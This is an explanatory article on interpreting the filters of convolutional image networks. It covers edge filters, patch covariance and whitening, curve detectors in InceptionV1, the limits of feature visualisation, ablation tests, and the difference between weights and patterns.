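# Reading the filters of small convolutional networks, and testing those readings by permuting pixels

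## What a convolutional filter computes and what it means to read one

A convolutional neural network is a neural network used mostly on images. It takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs, for instance, a score for each kind of object the image might show. Its characteristic part is the convolutional layer, which applies small grids of numbers, called filters or kernels, at every position of its input. These numbers, the weights, usually start out random, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a set of example images. After training, people often display the first layer's filters as tiny pictures and infer from them what the network detects. For example, they read a filter that is dark on the left and bright on the right as a detector of vertical edges. Such a reading makes several claims, and a picture of the weights is good evidence for only some of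 them. One way to test part of the reading is to shuffle the pixels of the training images, train the same network again, and check whether the filters still have the same structure.

### The computation

Take a greyscale image and a 3×3 filter. The layer lays the filter over a piece of the image of the same size, called a patch. It multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, sums the nine products and adds one more learned number, the bias. With w for the filter, x for the image and b for the bias, the result at row i and column j is

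h(i, j) = b + Σᵤ Σᵥ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v),

where u and v each run from −1 to 1. The filter then moves on, usually by one pixel, and the layer repeats the sum with the same weights. The results form a new grid, called a feature map or channel, and a layer with 32 filters produces 32 of them. Most networks then apply a non-linear function to every value. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone.

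A convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position so that shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, derives this reuse by imposing that requirement on a layer in which every output has its own weight for every pixel. For a 1000×1000 image and an output grid of equal size, this cuts the number of weights from a trillion to about four million. Restricting each output to a small neighbourhood cuts it further, to nine for a 3×3 filter. This second restriction matters for what follows because it means a first-layer filter receives only pixels that are close together.

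For a colour image, the filter has three weights at each position, one each for red, green and blue, and the sum runs over all of them. A 3×3 layer that turns a colour image into 64 feature maps therefore has 27 weights and one bias per filter, or 1,792 numbers across the 64 filters.

In mathematics, the operation above is called a cross-correlation, and a convolution flips the filter in both directions before multiplying. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that the two are interchangeable when the filter is learned, since training can arrive at the flipped weights. The unflipped version is easier to read because the filter's top left weight multiplies the patch's top left pixel.

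Suppose all three rows of the filter are (−1, 0, 1), the bias is zero, and dark pixels have the value 0 and bright pixels the value 1.

| Patch | Sum of products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly bright: every row is (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Dark left, bright right: every row is (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| The same edge at half the contrast: every row is (0, 0, ½) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bright left, dark right: every row is (1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 |
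| Horizontal edge: two dark rows above a bright one | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to zero, so brightening the whole patch by a constant doesn't change the output. The filter responds only to a difference between the left and right columns, and the ReLU sets the output to zero when that difference has the wrong sign. A network that needs to detect both kinds of vertical edge therefore needs a second filter with the signs reversed. The bias acts as a threshold. With a bias of −2, the full-contrast edge would still give 1, but the half-contrast edge would give 0. "Vertical edge filter" is a fair description on these patches, but a patch whose rows are (0, 1, 1) also gives 3 because the middle column has zero weight. This is a mild case of a filter's weights differing from the patterns it detects.

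Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* shows the same behaviour on a whole image with an even smaller edge filter, the pair (1, −1). The image is a black band on a white background. The output is 1 along the boundary where white changes to black, −1 along the opposite boundary, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, the output is 0 everywhere.

### From weights to pictures

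A first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel of the patch it covers, or three for a colour image, so its weights are laid out like a small image. Displaying them requires only a rule for turning weights into shades.

The small networks that students train to classify digits are the typical case. *Looking at parameters*, a lecture from Fleuret's deep learning course, shows the first layer of a LeNet, a small convolutional design from 1990s work on character recognition. Fleuret trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The layer has 32 filters of 5×5 weights, which he describes as "edge-like patterns in different orientations" and considers reasonable structures for classifying digits.

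The best-known pictures of filters come from larger networks. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat the state of the art on the ImageNet classification challenge in 2012 with AlexNet, whose first-layer filters are 11×11 pixels in colour and include striped and edge-like patterns as well as blobs of contrasting colour. Fleuret reads one of them as responding to a round green spot on red and another as responding to a diagonal red strip on blue. In a university lecture of January 2026, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) still display first-layer filters from AlexNet and from later networks such as ResNet and DenseNet.

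The picture of a filter depends on the rule that turns weights into shades. Weights can be negative but pixel values can't, so a display has to shift and rescale the weights, and many displays do this separately for each filter. A course page from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, draws the eight first-layer filters of a small MNIST network with a plotting command that by default makes each filter's lowest weight black and its highest white. Under that rule, a filter with rows (0, 1, 2) looks exactly like the one with rows (−1, 0, 1), but on a uniformly bright patch the first gives 9 and the second gives 0. The first gives only 6 on the edge, so it responds more to the uniform patch. Separate scaling also makes a filter with weights around a thousandth look as crisp as one with weights around 1, though the smaller weights may have a negligible effect on the rest of the network.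 To interpret a picture of a filter, a reader needs to know which shade represents zero and how large the weights are.

Filters in later layers are hard to read this way. Each of the 64 filters in the second layer of Fleuret's LeNet has a 5×5 grid of weights for each of the 32 first-layer channels, so a single filter has 800 weights, as many as the whole first layer. One can draw the 32 grids side by side, but a bright square in one of them means only that a high value of the corresponding channel at that position raises the output. To relate this to the image, one must already know what that channel responds to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) therefore label each channel with a synthetic image that shows what it responds to, and then display the weights between labelled channels. The first layer doesn't need such labels, which is why literal readings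 are mostly of first-layer filters.

### Three claims in one reading

A literal reading treats the displayed weights as a picture of the pattern the filter detects. In practice people seldom stop at detection. A tutorial on a personal blog, Numeric Jungle's *What CNNs Actually See*, is a handy specimen because it spells the whole reading out. It lets the visitor train a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and displays the 16 first-layer filters. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right, it explains, fires strongly at vertical boundaries in brightness. It goes on to explain that such patterns emerge because the training images contain many edges, and that detecting edges early helps with every class. (It also calls this filter a horizontal edge detector. The brightness changes horizontally, but the edge runs up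 and down, and most people would call that vertical.)

That is three separate claims, and it helps to have names for them.

*Selectivity* is the claim that the filter responds strongly to the pattern in question and weakly to others. The evidence for it comes from computing the filter's output for many patches and seeing which ones score high. The weights are also relevant, since a first-layer output is a sum that anyone can work out from them, as in the table above.

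*Origin* is the claim that the filter has this form because the training images contain such structure. Inspecting one trained network can't settle this, because the claim is about what would have happened with different images. The evidence comes from training again with something changed.

*Use* is the claim that the network relies on the filter for its task. Testing this claim requires deleting or replacing the filter and measuring how much worse the network does.

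A filter can respond most strongly to a particular pattern even if training didn't shape the filter or the network barely uses it. A filter filled with random numbers still responds more to some pattern than to any other of equal strength, although no image helped form it. A trained edge filter may be highly selective, but the network makes almost no use of it if the next layer gives its channel weights close to zero.

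A reading can easily be right about what a filter selects for but wrong about how the filter got its form. Dive into Deep Learning builds the (1, −1) edge filter by hand, then trains a second filter, starting from random weights, to reproduce the first one's outputs on the same image. After ten steps, one version of the code arrives at about (1.04, −0.93), which is correctly read as an edge filter. The filter took this form because of the target outputs, not because the image contains edges. If the targets had come from a blurring filter, training on the same image would have led towards a blur.

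An ordinary classifier is trained to predict class labels, so the labels are an alternative explanation for any structure in its filters, as are the random starting values, the training algorithm and the design of the network. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) trained the same network once with true labels and once with random labels, which left no visual categories to learn. They then compared how strongly the two first layers weighted different patterns of variation in the patches. The two profiles correlated at 0.90 or above on each of three image collections. So at least this aspect of first-layer structure does not depend on learning to recognise objects, which makes the blog's explanation that edges help with every class a much weaker account of where the filters come from. Chowers and Weiss conclude that the cause lies in the images, the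 training algorithm or both.

They also fixed the first layer at its random starting values, trained only the layers above it, and found almost no change in performance on CIFAR-10. The later layers evidently compensate. This shows that a network can learn the task without structured first-layer filters if it has random ones from the start. But a network trained with edge filters might not perform well without them, since its later layers have adjusted to those particular inputs.

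Pixel permutation mainly tests where a filter's structure comes from. A fixed permutation rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way, so each image keeps its label and its set of pixel values, but the relations between neighbouring pixels change. If edge-like filters reflect the edges in the images, a network trained on permuted images should not learn them.

### Patch covariance, principal components and whitening

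To make the claim of origin precise, we need to describe "the structure of the images" at the scale of a filter. The usual description is the patch covariance, which records how each pair of pixels varies together. To compute it, we take many patches from the training images, subtract each pixel's average value across the patches, and average the product of each pair of pixels. The result is large and positive if the two pixels tend to be bright together and dark together, and near zero if they have no linear relationship. For a 3×3 greyscale patch, the covariance is a 9×9 matrix with the variance of each pixel on the diagonal.

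Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. These figures are invented, but strong correlation between neighbours is typical of photographs, and Chowers and Weiss found correlations above 0.5 even between positions ten pixels apart. We can describe each patch by the sum and difference of its two pixel values, each divided by √2 to keep the scale, instead of by the values themselves. The sum then has variance 1.9, the difference has variance 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Nearly all the variation is therefore in overall brightness rather than in contrast between the neighbours.

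The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are the principal components of these patches. Principal components are the eigenvectors of the patch covariance, ordered from the most variable to the least. They are patterns at right angles to one another, and their strengths in a patch are uncorrelated. (Chowers and Weiss use the eigenvectors of the sum of p pᵀ over all patches p, which are the same once the averages have been subtracted.) Each component has as many entries as the patch has pixel values, so it can be drawn as a small image and compared with a filter. The second component in the example is a two-pixel edge filter. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) compares AlexNet's 11×11 filters with the principal components of 3.1 million colour patches of the same size from ImageNet. The network's colour filters largely follow the two colour contrasts found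 among the top components.

Whitening also evens out the variances. It divides each component's strength by its standard deviation, here √1.9 for the sum and √0.1 for the difference, so the outputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 each. Components that vary less across patches are amplified more, so the difference between the pixels gets more than four times the gain of their sum. In terms of the pixels themselves, each whitened output equals 1.94 times one pixel minus 1.22 times its neighbour. With more pixels in a patch, this becomes a centre-surround filter, which has a strong weight in the middle and weaker ones of opposite sign around it. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) shows filters of this form, obtained by whitening photographic patches.

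Neither the edge filter nor the centre-surround filter required a classifier or labels. Both depend on the correlation between neighbouring pixels. If the two pixels were uncorrelated and had equal variances, their sum and difference would vary equally, so no direction would stand out as a principal component, and whitening would leave each pixel as it was.

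## How to check what a filter responds to and whether the network needs it

Selectivity and use are properties of an already trained network, so most tests of them need no new training run. The case for judging first-layer selectivity from the weights is strong because each filter acts directly on the pixels, and its weights and bias determine its output for every possible patch. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes first-layer weights as "contextualized automatically", unlike weights in deeper layers.

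That makes the deeper layers the harder test of whether such readings hold up. The most thorough attempt concerns a handful of units that appear to detect curves. (A unit here is one output channel.)

### Ten curve detectors

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014, trained on ImageNet. Ten units in one of its early layers seem to respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. A team at OpenAI spent months testing this reading. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven arguments for it and reports similar units in every non-trivial vision model the team examined carefully.

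Feature visualisation starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises a unit's output. For the curve units, it produces an image of a curve every time, even with an added term that rewards variety among the images. This is evidence that curves cause the high output, because everything in the final image got there by raising the output. Photographs that produce a high output show only a correlation. Olah gives the example of a unit for which the photographs with the highest output all contain dog heads. The unit could be detecting snouts, or a kind of fur that only heads have. Its feature visualisation has a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests that it detects the whole head.

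But a feature visualisation shows only what produces a unit's highest outputs. A unit could respond most strongly to curves and moderately to something different. The team therefore sampled photographs from the whole range of outputs of one curve unit. This unit's output is positive in about 11% of cases, and its average before the ReLU is around −200, so it is usually far from firing. The strongest outputs come from curves at the expected orientation, and weaker positive ones from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Outputs near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation. A curve detector would be expected to show this gradual decline, and a second, unrelated kind of image in the middle of the range would have been evidence against that reading.

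One member of the team then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's outputs. The outputs separated his labels well, but strong outputs are so rare that most of the images he counted as curves seem to fall where the unit responds weakly or not at all. The team attributes this at least partly to labelling errors. When images are weighted by the output they produce, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. The team traced what had raised the output in the remaining images and found that many contained faint curves the labeller had missed. That may be right, but the tracing relied on the network's own earlier units, so it isn't an independent check.

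Photographs also leave open the possibility that this unit detects clocks, since many of the images that excite it most are of clocks. To rule that out, the team rendered plain curves, varied their orientation and curvature separately, and recorded the output for each. Some of these drawings, which contained no clocks, pushed the output 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The unit responded less to sharp angles than to curves, and its response grew as the team rounded the angles off. It responded partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. When the team rotated photographs, each unit's output fell as its neighbour's rose.

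The drawings also showed that the units were flawed, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move their output by several standard deviations. So "responds to curves at this angle" describes the general trend well but can fail for an individual image. Any set of drawings also leaves out stimuli that nobody thought to draw.

Reading the weights narrows that gap, because any second stimulus must reach the unit through some connection. Each curve unit gets its main input from simpler curve and line units in earlier layers, through positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. Olah and colleagues found nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing, though they mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

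In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors by hand. The builder set the weights using only the algorithm the team had read from the trained network, without consulting the trained weights. According to Olah, a small program filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, around 50,000 parameters in total. The artificial units responded to the drawn curves roughly as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but they work less well with varied colours and textures.

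This test is demanding because a vague or mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not produce a working detector. It shows that the algorithm is sufficient for this pattern of responses, but it doesn't rule out that the trained units do something else too, since the comparison used only drawn curves. Olah and colleagues accept that the units may also respond to a secondary stimulus, but claim that any such stimulus must be rare or have a weaker effect.

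Studying units one at a time can also miss features. At some orientations, none of the ten units responds much to curves. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on this layer's outputs, which describes them as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Each pattern can involve many units. Several of the patterns respond to curves at the missing orientations. Gorton also decomposed a unit that responds to curves at two very different orientations. It split mainly into two single-curve patterns and one that still mixed the two curves, and the mixed pattern shrank when Gorton increased the sparsity. Gorton calls this a very early report based on examples. If the results hold up, some of the network's curve detectors are spread over several filters and can't be found by inspecting filters individually.

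### The same tests on an edge filter

We can do most of this on paper for a first-layer filter. For example, if a 3×3 filter has a bias of zero and its rows are all (−1, 0, 1), we can calculate how its output changes as an edge tilts away from vertical by an angle θ.

It's easiest to start with a smooth gradient, where brightness rises by s per pixel at right angles to the edge. The pixel u rows and v columns from the centre then has brightness s(v cos θ + u sin θ) plus a constant. When we multiply by the weights and add up, the constant and the sin θ terms cancel. The output is

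h(θ) = 6s cos θ.

So, based on the weights, the tuning curve should be a cosine that peaks for a vertical gradient, falls to half its peak at 60° from vertical, and reaches zero for a horizontal gradient. Past horizontal, the output is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

A sharp edge through the middle of the patch gives a slightly different curve. Each pixel's brightness is the fraction of its area on the bright side of the edge. Up to a tilt of about 18°, the edge stays inside the middle column, where the weights are zero, so the output stays at 3. From 45° to 90°, the output is 2/tan θ. The table shows both curves, with the gradient scaled to the same peak, and the output for the sharp edge when the bias is −2.

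| Tilt from vertical | Smooth gradient | Sharp edge | Sharp edge, bias −2, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 15° | 2.90 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 2.60 | 2.77 | 0.77 |
| 45° | 2.12 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 75° | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who reads this filter by eye would correctly identify it as a vertical edge detector. They would probably not guess that tilting the edge by 15° doesn't weaken the response, or that whether the unit still responds at 60° depends only on the bias, which a picture of the weights doesn't show.

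You can measure the curve in a trained network by rendering the edges at many angles, preprocessing them like the training images, running them through the network and recording the channel's response. In the first layer, the measured curve must match the calculated one, because both come from the same sum. If they differ, there is a mistake in the setup. For example, the plot may show the filter flipped or with its colour channels swapped, or the calculation may leave out a rescaling of the pixel values.

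The filter also responds to patches that aren't edges. If every pixel is either black or white, there are only 512 possible patches, so we can try them all. Eight of them give the maximum output of 3. All eight have a black left column and a white right column, but only two are clean edges, and the other six have a mixed middle column. Another 168 patches give 1 or 2, including one that is black except for a single white pixel in the right column. The accurate description of this filter is therefore "the right column is brighter than the left". Whether that amounts to detecting vertical edges depends on how often the training images contain edges compared with other patches that fit the description, so dataset examples matter even when we know all the weights. It takes little effort to sort patches from the training images by output and look at a sample from each part of the range.

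### How far synthetic images can be trusted

Understanding a first-layer filter doesn't require feature visualisation, but readings of later layers rely on it heavily. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether it helps people. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how its response changes when part of an image is hidden.

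The experimenters took units from nine layers of InceptionV1 and, for each unit, a photograph that activates it strongly. They made two copies of the photograph and covered part of each with a plain square of 90×90 pixels, placed where it reduced the unit's output most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were also shown nine reference images for the unit. Depending on the group, these were feature visualisations, strongly activating photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important region. A control group saw no references. Each group had 50 lay participants, and the study's two first authors also did every version as experts.

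| Reference images | Lay participants correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Mixture | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Feature visualisations helped by only about seven percentage points, and photographs helped just as much. Among the lay groups, only the one without references differed significantly from the others. Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Picking the copy whose main object stayed visible was right 63% of the time, as was picking the copy whose square covered the less varied region.

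These results show what people can infer from the images, not whether the images are accurate. A fixed square also often can't cover exactly the part that matters. Results varied a lot by unit, with a few easy ones and many close to chance. They undermine the common practice of naming a unit from a synthetic image alone, but they don't undermine the curve detectors, for which the OpenAI team had several other kinds of evidence.

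*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations depict almost anything, while its behaviour on natural images barely changes. Few people have to worry about such tampering, but the study also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If a feature visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do.

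To test this, Geirhos and colleagues made feature visualisations for the last layer, where each unit stands for one known class. They compared every layer's outputs for these images with its outputs for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of two different classes. The feature visualisations scored around 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

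The authors acknowledge that some of this is expected in early layers, since synthetic images differ from photographs in colour and fine texture. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to explain this way, because units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects. But the experiment covers only last-layer units, whose feature visualisations are produced by working back through the entire network, so it provides much less evidence about a curve unit near the input.

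Geirhos and colleagues also make a more general mathematical argument. At best, feature visualisation could reveal which inputs give a function's highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are. They prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing this does not guarantee that we can predict the output for another input, even approximately, or say whether it is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. This is true even if the function is just a weighted sum of two or more inputs.

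A first-layer filter before the ReLU is a weighted sum plus a bias, so this applies directly. For example, two invented filters for two-pixel patches have the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Both give their lowest output, 0, for an all-black patch and their highest, 1, for an all-white one, so a perfect feature visualisation would show the same white patch for both. But if only the left pixel is white, the first filter gives 0.9 and the second 0.1, a difference that is obvious from the weights. In the first layer, the weights are therefore better evidence than a synthetic image, and a critique of feature visualisation doesn't count against reading them.

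Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm them. They also recommend combining it with photographs, as the curve detector studies had already done. Other work, such as *VITAL* (2025), still aims to make the images more understandable.

### Whether the network needs the filter

To test use, one changes or deletes the filter and measures performance, and the timing of the change matters a great deal.

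Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights before training, to test whether trained first layers take their usual form because it is best for recognising objects. Trained filters respond most to patterns of intermediate fineness, whereas random ones respond about equally to patterns of any fineness. If the trained form were needed, a network with frozen random filters should do worse. They compared frozen and ordinary versions of VGG networks, a plain design built from stacks of 3×3 convolutions, at several depths on CIFAR-10. The gap between the two versions shrank as the networks got deeper, and in the deepest networks both versions had almost the same accuracy and loss, the error measure that training reduces.

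Later layers can make up for first-layer filters that don't detect the feature a task needs. Take two-pixel patches with brightness between 0 and 1, and suppose the task depends on the right pixel minus the left. A network with the edge filter (−1, 1) computes this difference in its first layer. Another network has fixed random filters, (1, 2) and (2, 3). Neither is an edge filter, and both respond most when the whole patch is bright. Their outputs are never negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Five times the first output minus three times the second equals the right pixel minus the left, so the next layer can detect the edge by learning those two multipliers.

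The same reasoning applies to a first layer with 64 filters, which turns the 27 values of a 3×3 colour patch into 64 numbers. Before the ReLU, the outputs of random filters almost always determine the patch exactly, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce the output of any filter that training might have found. The ReLU complicates this, but additional layers give a network more ways to compensate, which might be why depth helped.

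If we replace the filter in the network that learned (−1, 1) with (1, 2) after training and change nothing else, the next layer still treats a high value as an edge, but the highest value now comes from a uniformly bright patch. This network relied on its edge filter, even though a network trained from the start without one would have worked well. Chowers and Weiss's experiment therefore can't show whether an ordinary trained VGG uses its first-layer filters.

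| Change to the filters | Little or no loss of accuracy means | A large loss means |
|---|---|---|
| Fix them at random values, then train the rest | The task can be learned without trained filters in this layer | This design needs trained filters here, at least with this training method |
| Replace them after training and leave the rest fixed | This network barely depends on them, at least for these test images | This network depends on them as they are |
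| Replace them after training, then retrain the later layers | The later layers can adapt to other filters | The later layers can't recover what the old filters supplied |

Deleting a single filter, often called ablation, belongs in the second row. The simplest way is to set its channel to zero everywhere, but this can lower accuracy even when the channel carries little information about the image. If a channel always stays close to 2, for example, setting it to zero shifts every sum in the next layer that uses it, and later layers may then receive values that never occurred in training. Replacing the channel with its average over the training images removes the information but keeps the usual level, so comparing the two versions helps separate the effect of losing information from the effect of shifting the level.

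Overall accuracy can also hide the effect. Olah reports removing a unit from InceptionV1 that detects animal heads and necks facing right, after which the network misclassified animals that faced right. Olah gives no figures, but if such pictures made up 2% of a test set, getting all of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most two percentage points. It is more useful to compare accuracy on images that contain the pattern with accuracy on images that don't. If the reading is correct, accuracy should fall mainly on the images that contain it.

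Testing individual connections gives a finer-grained picture than testing whole filters. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a pruning method for AlexNet that scores each connection by its contribution to one category's output and removes the lowest-scoring ones. Categories needed a median of only 5.0% of the connections to keep 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well the pruned network can substitute for that output. A connection that one category doesn't need may still be essential for another. Andrade (2025) uses a similar procedure and then checks the pruned networks on new images. It makes sense to check filters on new images too, because a filter that seems unnecessary on one set may matter on another.

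Deleting a filter can also seem harmless because another filter responds to the same pattern. Suppose two filters both give 3 on a vertical edge, and a later unit fires when their sum exceeds 2. Deleting either filter leaves a sum of 3, so the unit still fires, but deleting both leaves 0 and it doesn't. Tested one at a time, each filter seems unnecessary, although the network needs at least one of them to detect the edge. First layers often contain several filters with similar orientations, so it's worth deleting them together as well as one at a time, and comparing the damage with that from deleting the same number of randomly chosen filters.

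## Why a filter's weights are not a picture of what it detects

Even in the first layer, where the weights act directly on the pixels, someone looking at a picture of the weights can misjudge what in the images raises the output. The most surprising mistake is to take a strong weight as a sign that the filter detects something at that pixel.

### Weights that cancel noise

The same problem arises in brain imaging, where researchers use measurements at many points in or around the head to train linear classifiers that tell mental states apart. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show that it can be badly wrong to assume the relevant activity occurs at the points with large weights. They distinguish the filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from the pattern, which describes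 how strongly that signal appears in each input.

A filter can give a large weight to a pixel that contains none of the signal it detects. Suppose the left pixel is x₁ = s + n and the right pixel is x₂ = n, where s is a signal and n is a disturbance that affects both pixels, such as the general level of light. Here s and n are independent, and each has variance 1. The filter w = (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Displayed as an image, it is an edge filter with equally strong weights on both sides, but the right pixel's weight only cancels the disturbance in the left pixel.

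For a filter with a single output y = wᵀx, the pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the patch covariance. Σw contains the covariance of each pixel with the output, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the output. Each entry of a is therefore the average change in that pixel when the output rises by 1. In the example, the left pixel has variance 2, the right pixel has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so

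Here Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], so Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0) and wᵀΣw = 1, which gives a = (1, 0).

The pattern correctly places the signal in the left pixel alone.

The uninformative input can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ only in their average on the first of two channels, and the noise in the channels is correlated. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. The formula again gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

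One simulation used measurements on an 8×8 grid, with a weak signal in two blobs and a much stronger distractor in two others, one of which overlapped the signal. The distractor gave most of the resulting filters an extra patch of strong weights. The patterns computed from those filters reproduced the layout of the signal well and varied less than the filters did from one simulated dataset to the next.

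Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, point out that the direction of the weights depends largely on the disturbance. If the right pixel in the first example were 2n instead of n, the filter would have to be (1, −½), although the signal hasn't changed. Now suppose the disturbance is equal in both pixels again, but the signal appears as 2s on the left and s on the right, so its pattern is (2, 1). The filter (1, −1) still outputs s. The same weights therefore fit two different signals, and only the covariance distinguishes them.

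In photographs, the correlation between neighbouring pixels has similar effects. Take two pixels with variance 1 and covariance 0.9. A filter that reads only the left pixel, (1, 0), has the pattern (1, 0.9), because the right pixel is usually bright when the left one is. The whitening filter for these pixels, (1.94, −1.22), has the pattern (0.85, 0.53). Its second weight is negative, yet on average both pixels are brighter when its output is higher. The edge filter (1, −1) has the pattern (½, −½), which has the same shape as the filter. The shapes match whenever the filter is a principal component of the patches, since multiplying it by Σ only rescales it, and they match for every filter if the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

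The weights show how the output would change if one pixel changed, and the pattern shows which pixels tend to vary with the output in these particular images, so it makes sense to display both. For the filter (1, 0), changing the right pixel has no effect on the output, although the pattern has a large entry there. Finding the pattern for a 3×3 colour filter takes only a 27×27 covariance matrix, computed from patches of the training images. If the weights and the pattern have the same shape, correlation between pixels is no reason to doubt the literal reading of the weights. A strong weight where the pattern is close to zero probably cancels something that the other weights pick up.

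The formula holds exactly for a first-layer filter before the ReLU, because the bias is a constant and doesn't affect any covariance. After the ReLU it can mislead, since it averages over all patches, including those where the unit's output is zero. Kindermans and colleagues therefore compute a separate pattern for patches with positive output:

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (wᵀ(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y])).

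Here y is the output before the ReLU, E₊ is the average over patches where y is positive, and E is the average over all patches. Suppose every patch has exactly one lit pixel, on the left or right equally often, with varying brightness. The filter (1, −1) has the ordinary pattern (½, −½), but a₊ is (1, 0), because when the unit fires, the right pixel is always black and only the left pixel's brightness varies.

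Kindermans and colleagues tested how much this matters in VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they estimated the signal in its input from either the weights or a learned pattern, subtracted that estimate, and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could still predict the unit's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder predicts the output poorly. In the first layer, using the weights removed some of the information about the output, which suggests that filters and patterns are similar there. In higher layers, using the weights removed little more information than using random directions, while using the learned patterns removed much more.

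The ordinary pattern and the ReLU version performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, so the ordinary pattern, which has the simpler formula, is a reasonable start for a single filter. But it did badly when the researchers tested the whole network by blanking out pieces of an image in order of their estimated importance and measuring how the classifier's confidence fell. Confidence fell by far the most steeply with the ReLU version, so small errors in individual units may add up over many layers.

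### One response from many patches

Even if the pixels are uncorrelated, a filter reduces the nine values of a 3×3 patch to a single number, so different patches can give the same output. For example, a vertical edge filter whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1), with a bias of zero, outputs 3 for an edge of contrast 1, with ones in the right column and zeros elsewhere. It also outputs 3 for a patch that is zero except for a single right-hand pixel of value 3. A pixel can have that value when preprocessing rescales the pixels to have variance 1.

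Almost any patch can produce a given filter output if it is scaled by the right amount. For any patch u where wᵀu isn't zero, multiplying u by 3/(wᵀu) makes the filter's output exactly 3. Kindermans and colleagues similarly point out that estimating a signal from a unit's weights and output has infinitely many solutions unless the data supply further constraints.

The literal reading is partly correct, because among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one proportional to the weights gives the highest output. But the output depends on the patch's strength as well as how well it matches the weights. We can measure the match alone by subtracting the patch's average brightness, which doesn't affect this filter's output, and then dividing the output by the lengths of the patch and the filter (the square roots of their summed squares). A perfect match scores 1. The edge scores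 0.87 and the single pixel 0.43, whatever their contrast.

The next layer receives only the output, not this score, so it needs other filters to resolve the ambiguity. For example, a filter with the rows (−1, −1, −1), (2, 2, 2) and (−1, −1, −1) gives 0 for the edge and 6 for a single pixel of value 3 in the middle row. The features a network can detect in a patch therefore depend on its filters as a set, and may not match any one filter.

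### Features that span several filters

If V is the vertical edge filter and H is the horizontal one, with rows (−1, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), then V + H is a diagonal edge filter with rows (−2, −1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2). V − H is the other diagonal. A later layer can recover V as half the sum of the two diagonal filters and H as half their difference. Without a ReLU, a network with a vertical and a horizontal filter can therefore compute exactly the same things as one with two diagonal filters, even though someone reading the filters as pictures would list different detectors for the two networks.

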